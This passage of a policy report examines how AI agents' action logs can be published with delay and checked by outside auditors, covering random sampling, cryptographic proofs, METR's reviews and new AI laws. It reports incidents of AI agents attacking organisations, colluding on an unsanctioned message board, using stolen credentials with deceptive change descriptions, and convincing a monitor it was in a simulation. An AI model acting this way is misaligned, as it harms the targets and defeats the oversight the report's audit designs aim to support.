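Even accurate figures can mislead if the operator has chosen which findings they cover. In May, Anthropic reported that reviewers had confirmed a high or critical rating for 62% of the findings that Claude had rated that way. In the November dashboard's chart, the firms agreed with 96% of such ratings. Claude's judgement may have improved, but the chart covers only reviewed findings that are in the ledger, and Anthropic prioritises reporting the most severe flaws. Findings that the firms downgraded are therefore less likely to be in the chart. Garrity's September comparison with maintainers' ratings was much less favourable. Where both ratings were available, Claude had rated 91.5% of findings high or critical, and the maintainers had rated 51.3% that way.

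### Google's table of open reports

Google's Project Zero, the security team whose deadlines this report used earlier as a model, publishes almost the opposite information. Since 29 July 2025 it has run a trial called Reporting Transparency. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it publishes the maker, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but no severity rating or technical details. Google also planned to apply the policy to reports from Big Sleep, a flaw-finding AI system that Project Zero developed with Google DeepMind. Big Sleep has its own public tracker.

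Early notice is meant to shorten the upstream patch gap described earlier. Willis hoped it would prompt a phone maker, for example, to ask its chip supplier for a fix, and would let the public follow that fix until it reached users' devices. Anthropic's hashes can't do this, because nobody can tell from them which company to ask.

One objection is that the notice also tells attackers where to look. Project Zero replies that all complex software has flaws, so the news that one exists in a named product is of little use. That argument is persuasive for a single flaw in a large product, but less so for the list in Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* (2025) as updated on 3 November 2026. Of 44 open reports, 25 concerned Apple's image codecs, the software that decodes picture files, and ten of those dated from a single day in August. An attacker could reasonably infer that a determined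 search of this code would find many flaws. Attackers already knew that image decoders were a promising target, so the list may not have told them much. But now that language models have made rediscovery more likely, even a rough pointer is more useful to them than it was in 2025.

The benefit may also be smaller for these reports. Willis accepted that notices would annoy makers that have no other companies waiting for their fixes, but said such makers accounted for a minority of Project Zero's reports. On 3 November, 33 of the 44 open reports had gone to Apple, which mostly delivers its software directly to users. For those flaws, the notice puts pressure on Apple and alerts attackers, but there is usually no separate phone maker to warn.

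In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025), security specialist Bruce Schneier liked the pressure the trial added on makers to fix flaws quickly, but feared that notices without a severity rating could cause needless panic. He also noted that Google isn't neutral, since it benefits when people lose confidence in its competitors' products.

The published results ease the worry about neutrality somewhat, because they include Google's own delays. Three of the first six flaws on the list were in BigWave, which The Record described as apparently an internal Google product. They took about 200 days to fix, longer than any other repaired flaw in Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency 2025* (2025). On 3 November 2026, the main page listed six unfixed flaws that were past their deadline. Five were in Google's own Android software or Pixel phones, and the oldest two dated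 from 17 March. Google could still choose to look for flaws mainly in competitors' products.

The trial was still running in November 2026, though its records have gaps. Google promised to update the page for 2025 weekly until every flaw from that year was fixed, but the latest update, from 17 March 2026, lists one Android flaw as still open. A reader can't tell whether Google has failed to fix the flaw or failed to update the page. Google has also had limited success tracking whether fixes reach users' devices. For 46 of the 57 closed reports from 2026, the column for the first protected device is marked "Unknown".

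### The EU's moderation database

The EU's database of content moderation decisions, described at the start, publishes entries at once, with no security delay. It receives about 21 million statements a day, or 240 a second. Each statement includes the kind of restriction, the legal or contractual ground, the type of content, the relevant dates, and whether the platform used automation to find the content and to make the decision.

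Readers can calculate many statistics from the published data, but the platforms fill in the fields themselves, so the published share of fully automated decisions is only as reliable as their entries. If Trujillo and colleagues are right to doubt X's reports of almost no automation, the true share is higher than the published one.

Readers could not have discovered from the database alone that most of LinkedIn's statements were missing, because each statement in it might be accurate. They had to compare the database with the total in LinkedIn's periodic report.

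The database therefore lacks a count of the entries still missing, which a delayed log can easily provide. If the agency published only 1,000 of a day's 1,300 entries on the release date, anyone could see from the earlier hashes that 300 were missing.

### What the agency's page should show

The agency's page needs to show readers what they can't yet see and whether any of it is late. On 10 April it could look like this:

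| Item | Value on 10 April |
|---|---|
| Entries not yet released | About 40,000 |
| Released entries with hidden fields | 310 |
| Oldest overdue entry | No. 88 of 1 February: due 2 April, 8 days late |
| Entry 121 | Action 3 March; hash published 4 March; partly released 2 April; remaining fields due by 2 May |
| Latest change of definition | From 1 April, the count of actions includes refused attempts. March: 40,000 under the old rule, 43,000 under the new one |
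| Latest correction | Entry 97: model version corrected on 6 April, with the old value struck through |
| Page updated | 10 April, 06:00; next update 11 April, 06:00 |

The number of unreleased entries should stay near 40,000, so it mostly reflects the system working normally. A backlog of 900 entries would raise it by only about 2%. A growing backlog shows up much sooner in the count of entries that are already partly public, or past day 30 with nothing released, so the agency should keep that count separate.

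The oldest overdue entry is more informative than the average delay. If one entry in 40,000 appeared 300 days late and the rest on time, the average would rise by only about 11 minutes. The page should give the entry's number and dates but not name the server, because a long delay may mean the server is still vulnerable.

For each withheld field, the page should give the latest permitted release date, not the expected one. The agency expects to release the rest of entry 121 on 12 April, the day after the fourteenth and last server gets the fix. If the page gave that date in advance, an attacker could infer how long the last server will stay vulnerable. The latest permitted date, 2 May, comes from a general rule and reveals less.

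The agency also needs to record when each item appeared. Garrity found that the reveal dates in Anthropic's ledger didn't match the days when the details came out, because Anthropic posted them later in bulk. If the agency publishes an item two weeks late, the page should show both the planned date and the actual one. Showing the dates of the last and next updates would prevent confusion like that over Google's old Android entry.

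When a definition changes, the agency should publish the most recent earlier figure under both the old and new definitions. Otherwise, a reader who sees 40,000 actions in March and 43,000 in April may think the agent has become busier. Anthropic explained why three of its totals fell in November, but without corrected October figures, readers could not tell how much of the change came from the clean-up and how much from a month of new reports.

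### How live counts can reveal an operation

A page without names or details can still warn an intruder if its counts change in real time. Suppose someone logs in with a stolen staff password at 13:00 and keeps the agency's page open. At 13:40 the number of entries held for investigations goes from 0 to 6. The intruder knows that the agency has noticed the break-in, and leaves before anyone can find out what else the stolen password opened. A patient intruder could also try one suspicious action at a time and watch the count to learn which ones the agency detects.

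Combining investigations with repairs in one count would help, but a sudden jump from 310 to 360 would still look suspicious. The agency should update the page once a day at a fixed time, and it could publish the more sensitive counts weekly or in ranges such as "250 to 500". It can publish the exact figures when the investigation is over.

The tier that the agency publishes with each hash creates a similar problem, because a 180-day limit would reveal an investigation the next morning. To hide this, the agency could publish the same number of 180-day hashes every day, for example 50, and fill the unused places with hashes of blank entries. It would open the blanks on day 180, so readers could then check how many of the entries were real. The number has to be high enough for a busy day, because a fifty-first hash would reveal the investigation.

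Anthropic's ledger would have a similar problem if it were updated in real time. Open-source projects publish their code changes, often without saying which ones repair a security flaw. If an entry changed to "fixed" a minute after a project uploaded new code, an attacker could match the two and study the repair before most users had installed it. The bulk updates that Garrity criticises make such matching much harder, but they also mean that outsiders cannot tell for weeks whether Anthropic is meeting its deadlines. Anthropic could avoid both problems by publishing the number of overdue entries every day and updating individual entries only in batches.

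## How outside auditors check entries the public cannot yet read

The agency's public page shows whether entries are late, but not whether those still withheld are accurate. The agency lets an outside auditor read the withheld entries to check them, but the public can't see the auditor's evidence. A good procedure limits how much readers have to take on trust by publicly recording which entries the auditor opened and letting anyone check later that the agency released the same ones.

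### From checkpoint to release

At 06:00 on 4 March, the agency fixes the 1,300 entries of 3 March by publishing a checkpoint, which outside witnesses sign.

At noon, a public random value decides which entries the auditor will read. It comes from a randomness beacon, a service that publishes an unpredictable number at fixed times. A group of universities and companies jointly runs one called drand, so that no single member can predict or choose the result. The agency has announced in advance that it will use the first value after noon, which stops it from waiting for a value it likes. Anyone can turn that value, R, into entry numbers:

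entry(j) = 1 + (H(R, j) mod 1,300), for j = 1, 2, 3 and so on

Here "mod 1,300" means the remainder after dividing by 1,300. If the first hash, read as a number, were 48,291 (real hashes are far longer), the remainder would be 191 and the auditor would read entry 192. The calculation continues until it has picked ten different entries for the day, or about 300 a month.

Suppose entry 121 is among the ten. The agency gives the auditor the full entry, its salts and a Merkle proof. If the agency refuses or says it has lost the entry, the auditor records a failure and doesn't accept a substitute, because otherwise the agency could withhold the entries it had falsified.

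The auditor first checks that the entry produces the hash from that morning, then compares it with the permit server's own history. It should get that history from the server directly, since the agency could edit a copy. Checking on 5 March also means the history is still available if the server keeps it for only 14 days.

The auditor then picks ten changes from the servers' histories and looks for them in the log, because a sample drawn from the log cannot reveal missing entries. Zhao takes the idea of using two checks from financial auditing, which separates checking that recorded events happened from checking that every event was recorded.

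Each week the auditor publishes a finding. For example, the auditor might report opening 70 entries, of which 68 agreed with an outside record, one contradicted the server's history, and one could not be checked because no outside record existed. The finding lists each entry's number and hash but not its content.

On 2 April the agency releases entry 121 with three fields still hidden, and on 12 April it releases the rest. Anyone can then compute the entry's hash and compare it with the one in the auditor's finding. A match shows that the auditor read the version the public now has. The comparison also exposes an agency that made two commitments for entry 121, showed the auditor the accurate one and released the other.

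### Why selection has to follow the commitment

If the agency knew on 3 March which ten entries the auditor would read, it could record those ten accurately and falsify any of the other 1,290. If it learned the random value shortly before publishing the checkpoint, it could still rearrange the entries so that the false ones fell in positions the auditor would not check.

Using the checkpoint's own top hash as the random value would let the agency steer the auditor away from false entries. The agency can't know the hash before it has fixed the entries, but if it dislikes the resulting selection, it can change one salt, which changes the top hash and therefore the selection. Suppose 100 of the day's 1,300 entries are false. A random choice of ten misses all of them about 45% of the time, so the agency would probably get a selection with only true entries within two or three attempts. The whole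 search would take less than a second.

A public random value also protects readers from a friendly auditor, who might otherwise choose entries that are unlikely to cause trouble.

### How many entries the auditor has to read

Let p be the share of false entries and n the number that the auditor reads. Each entry is sound with probability 1 − p, so all n are sound with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of finding at least one false entry is therefore:

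1 − (1 − p)^n

For a 95% chance with the agency's monthly log, at ten minutes an entry, this gives:

| False entries among 40,000 | Share | Entries to read | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1% | 299 | 50 hours |
| 40 | 0.1% | 2,995 | 499 hours |
| 1 | 0.0025% | 38,000 | 6,333 hours |

The last row needs a different calculation. The formula allows for drawing the same entry twice, which hardly matters for a small sample but would give about 120,000 draws for a single false entry. Without repeats, the chance of finding that entry equals the share of the log that the auditor reads, so a 95% chance requires reading 38,000 of the 40,000 entries. That would take about 40 full-time people.

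Checking ten entries a day is enough to catch an agency that falsifies its log on a large scale, but it is unlikely to catch one that hides a single mistake. Even if the auditor reads 299 entries and finds nothing wrong, the month's log could still contain 300 false entries.

If the auditor misses one in five of the false entries it checks, it needs to check 373 entries instead of 299. The chance of catching an agency rises if the agency keeps cheating. An agency that falsifies five entries a month has a 4% chance of being caught in any one month, and about 36% over a year.

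### Full review of high-risk actions

The mistakes that an agency most wants to hide are likely to be rare, so the auditor should read every entry recording a type of action that could do serious harm. For the maintenance agent, these would be actions that delete data, change who can log in, send something outside the agency, alter a security setting or touch the log itself. The auditor should also read every entry that the agency wants to withhold beyond day 30. If there are 400 such entries a month, reading them takes 67 hours, in addition to the 50 hours for the random sample of the rest. Entry 121 recorded a change to a security setting, so the auditor would certainly read it. A random sample alone would have had less than a 1% chance of including it.

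Full review depends on correct labels. If the agency's software labels a deletion as a status check, the deletion goes into the large group of entries that the auditor only samples. The servers' histories can reveal the mislabeling, because they list deletions regardless of their labels in the log.

Random sampling works poorly for finding rare events, as Anthropic's search for its own incidents, described earlier, shows. According to Anthropic, the four incidents consisted of seven runs among the roughly 481 million transcripts it searched. A random sample of one million would have had about a 1.5% chance of including even one of the seven. Anthropic instead screened every transcript with software that looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. The software flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed.

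Screening can miss bad transcripts. The first stage finds only those with signs that somebody thought to look for, and the second relies on a model's judgement. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning, and they would have missed the most serious incident because the monitor also accepted the model's argument that it was in a simulation. An auditor can test a screen with planted cases, as the agency can test its scanner. Sampling the transcripts that the screen passed over helps less. If a sample of 3,000 contained no bad transcripts, that would suggest only that fewer than 0.1% of the 472 million were bad, which could still be almost 472,000.

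### Four ways to give an auditor access

So far the auditor has received a copy of each entry it checks. The agency could instead require the auditor to read entries in a supervised room, run the auditor's queries on the agency's own machines, or prove facts about an entry without revealing its contents.

| Access | What the auditor can miss | What could leak |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | Anything the operator left out of the copies | Every copied entry, if someone breaks into the auditor's systems |
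| Supervised reading room | Patterns that take more time or better tools than the room allows | Whatever the auditor remembers or writes down |
| Queries on the operator's machines | Whatever nobody thought to ask, and false answers from a machine the operator controls | Single entries, through a series of narrow questions |
| Cryptographic proofs | A false entry that satisfies the rule being proved | Details left outside the encryption |

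Copies let auditors work at their own pace and with their own software, but they also give attackers a second target. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, holds confidential information from several AI companies. In its August security update, METR (2026) described two attacks on its systems. In March, attackers stole a key for using public AI models and ran up a large bill. In May, others probed its servers and tried to get internal data through a connection METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes neither group reached sensitive information, but it treated both attacks as near misses.

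An auditor can limit the damage from a leak by restricting who knows what. In February, METR (2026) outlined a policy with six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Bindschaedler and colleagues use a separate key for each entry, so a thief who broke into the auditor's systems would get only the ten entries selected that day.

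In a reading room, the operator keeps the entries and can see what the auditor opens. That reduces leaks, but the operator also learns what the auditor suspects. The amount of time the auditor has matters more. An auditor can compare one entry with a server's history in ten minutes, but to notice that the agent installs fixes late on one department's servers, the auditor needs months of entries and permission to run software on them.

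An auditor can query the log by sending the agency a program and getting back only the answer. The program should first recompute the log's top hash from the entries it reads and compare it with the published checkpoint, to detect whether the agency has given it a different log. But a dishonest operator could tamper with the program or invent its output, so the auditor needs some control over the machine.

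Several narrow queries together can also reveal an entry that no single answer would. If the auditor asks how many security settings the agent changed on 3 March, and then how many it changed that day on every server except permit-01, the difference shows whether it changed any on permit-01. The agency could protect single entries by refusing to answer when a count is below ten, but this would also hide the rare events that the auditor most needs to find.

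A cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof can show that a hidden entry satisfies a rule, for example that its permission is on a list of approved grants, without revealing the entry. The method works only for rules that can be written as an exact calculation, so it can show that a change had a valid grant but not that the change was sensible. It also checks only what the log contains, so a false entry can still have a valid proof.

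Bindschaedler and colleagues built a simpler system, in which an auditor can confirm that an entry belongs to the log without decrypting it. The auditor can't check whether the entry's content met a policy, which the researchers leave to future work. The auditor still learns something about the entry, because the tool's name and the time of the action stay unencrypted. For entry 121, these would show that the agent changed a server setting at 02:14.

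### Proving which model produced an output

Each of the agency's entries names the model version the agent used. An auditor may want to check that the name is accurate, since an operator could log an approved model while running a cheaper or altered one. Showing that an output came from the stated model is called provable inference, a problem Anthropic took up in November 2026.

One general way to check an entry is to give the stated model the recorded input and calculate how likely it was to produce the recorded output. This is faster than the original run because a model can check many words of a known text at once but has to write them one after another. However, the auditor needs the model and the complete input, which may contain passwords or personal details. The same model can also give slightly different results on different hardware, so the auditor has to accept small differences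 and might miss a slightly altered model.

A zero-knowledge proof lets the auditor check a model's run without access to the model or the hidden input, but the operator has to do much more computing. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang generated a proof for one run of a 13-billion-parameter model, small by today's standards, in just under 15 minutes. At 15 minutes each, proofs for all 40,000 of the agency's monthly actions would take 10,000 hours of computing, while proofs for a random sample of 300 would take a more realistic 75 hours.

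Each method links an output to a model and an input, but doesn't show that the input was accurate, that the agent carried out what the model wrote, or that the action was a good idea. The permit server's history is still better evidence of what happened at 02:14.

### What METR could see and publish in 2026

The clearest test of outside review in 2026 should have been METR's investigation of the four incidents in which Claude attacked real organisations. Under the agreement Anthropic announced in September, METR could read transcripts from well outside the period of the incidents and interview employees, who were free to share confidential information. The first term was eight weeks and could be extended, and Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as METR thought necessary.

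The preparation itself led Anthropic to the fourth incident. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* notes that a company's legal duty to report an incident begins only when the company knows about it. An outside request for records can prompt a company to look for incidents it has not yet found.

But METR had published no report on the investigation by early December. Its *Updates* page listed none on 23 November, and its front page featured none on 5 December. Eight weeks after the September announcement was early November, so METR may have needed the extension. Until it publishes, outsiders have only Anthropic's account of the incidents and can't tell what METR found or whether Anthropic asked for redactions.

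METR's completed investigation of OpenAI's agents gives a better idea of what such work involves. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined the agents' attack on Hugging Face. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that they worked on OpenAI's premises for six days, without payment. The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 took part in the attack.

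METR's investigators worked under considerable restrictions. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit, then let them return twice when the data proved insufficient. The investigation covered only activity from 7 to 13 July, although the agents had been using the message board since May. The investigators also couldn't run the internal model that was mainly responsible, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, so they couldn't test how it would have behaved in slightly different circumstances.

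METR's reviewers also had too little time to read the transcripts themselves, so they relied heavily on OpenAI's own models, including one that had played a minor part in the attack. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project and had given the change a harmless-sounding description. The model's summary of the transcript didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. METR found no evidence that the model had understated it on purpose, but an auditor would do better to use a model from a different company, or at least one that had no part in the events.

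According to noze, 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed, which gives auditors another reason to compare every log with an independent record.

### More access, more redaction

METR's other reviews of Anthropic in autumn 2026 came with different terms:

| Review | What METR worked from | Anthropic's power over the text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1, 1 September | 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire, an interview and a few tests of its own | It could review and edit the summary | METR approved the final text |
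| Risks from misaligned models, 20 October | Anthropic's internal risk report | It could redact the review or veto its publication | No redactions, minor changes of wording |
| How far AI speeds up Anthropic's research, 5 November | Internal data and about fifteen interviews | It could redact non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence |

METR (2026), which tested the model for ten working days, gives the terms of the first review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) give those of the second in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* and describe their work as fairly lightweight.

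The third was much more thorough. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). In October Anthropic formally announced what it called employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and desks.

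In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, though it wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR says it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers can't check much of the reasoning. Anthropic said the redacted information could help other AI developers move faster.

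The review that drew on the most confidential evidence was therefore the hardest for outsiders to check. This is partly unavoidable, because a reviewer who has read only a company's report knows little that must be kept secret. The November assessment was still useful because METR had the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether a conclusion depended heavily on them. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are, though not what is in them.

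An auditor can also judge the redactions. When METR (2025) reviewed a report on whether Anthropic's models might sabotage the company's work, it received evidence that the public version left out. It found that Anthropic's published reasons justified the redactions on balance and that the public version marked them accurately. The agency's auditor could likewise confirm on 2 April that the three hidden fields in entry 121 concern unfinished repairs, ten days before readers can see for themselves.

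### Who pays and who may publish

An auditor whose income depends on the operator has a reason to be lenient. METR avoids the most direct form of this conflict. It relies mainly on donations, takes no money from AI companies, and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. It does accept free use of the companies' models. For the OpenAI investigation, METR valued this access at about $400,000 at ordinary customer prices.

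Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate, or depend on it financially or operationally. METR is more independent financially than operationally, since it uses equipment and access that Anthropic provides. Anthropic can also decline to invite it back. Nothing suggests that this has softened METR's conclusions, but an evaluator that needs a company's permission for its next investigation has a reason to avoid offending that company.

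A public agency's auditor can be more independent because someone other than the agency can hire it. The legislature could hire the auditor for three years at a fixed fee, under a contract the agency can't end early. A rule should still guarantee the auditor's access, so that the agency can't respond to a critical finding by opening fewer entries to it.

The agency will want to read each finding before publication, in case it reveals something dangerous. That is reasonable if the agency can remove only details and must do so within a fixed time, such as seven days. It shouldn't be able to remove the verdict, the number of entries checked or the fact that it asked for a redaction. If it could veto whole findings, a favourable one would mean little, because readers might never see the unfavourable ones.

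### What happens in a dispute

An auditor might find a file deletion that appears in a server's history but not in the log. The agency might reply that a technician deleted the file by hand, so the agent had nothing to record. If the server's history shows the deletion under the technician's login, that confirms the agency's explanation. If the agent and the technician share an account, neither the auditor nor the agency can prove which of them deleted the file. The auditor should then call the claim undecidable, name the missing record and publish the agency's reply next to the verdict. The agency can give the agent its own login before the next audit.

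A third party needs to settle any dispute over a redaction, because the auditor can't argue its case in public without revealing the detail. A judge or regulator could read the entry in private and rule within a couple of weeks. In the meantime, the auditor should publish the rest of the finding and note that one passage is in dispute.

### What authorities and auditors can see by law

The American state laws on frontier AI give authorities information before the public gets it, but that information covers incidents rather than everyday actions. Besides the confidential incident reports described earlier, California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally.

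Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The audits start in 2028. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, compared with 15 days in California. New York has already opened registration for large developers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

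The three laws share the same narrow definition of a reportable incident. Arnold and Llerena explain that three of its four categories require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and the incident shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. They doubt that the attack on Hugging Face meets all these conditions. A developer often can't know whether an incident meets them until someone has investigated it, and the report is supposed to start that investigation.

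The reports can contain little more than a date and a summary. Arnold and Llerena also criticise some state laws for limiting the sharing of what developers report about their internal use of AI. A state office may therefore learn something important about national security that it can't share with the federal officials who could act on it.

The EU's AI Act is the only one of these laws that requires action logs, and only for high-risk systems. Once the duty applies, a national authority can ask a provider for the logs the provider controls, but it must give reasons. The public has no such right. The Act also sets up a register of high-risk systems. Systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a secure section that only the European Commission and national authorities can read. The register describes systems but doesn't record their individual actions, so even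 an official with full access couldn't use it to find out what a system did on a particular day.

In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026, AI companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. The Reuters article *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to hire theirs by 31 December.

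| Rule | Who sees more than the public, or sees it earlier | Status on 5 December 2026 | Action logs required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | In force | No |
| New York RAISE Act | State authorities | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | State authorities; independent auditors from 2028 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | No |
| EU AI Act, logging duty | National authorities, on request | Applies from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Yes, for high-risk systems |
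| EU AI Act, closed part of the register | European Commission and national authorities | High-risk rules for these uses apply from 2 December 2027 | No, it lists systems |
| White House accord | Outside auditors | Voluntary; auditors due by 31 December 2026 | Not among the pledges reported so far |

The accord's minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. They could require companies to keep action logs and open them to the new auditors, but a company that hires its auditor in December will have to agree on the terms of access before it knows what the standards require.
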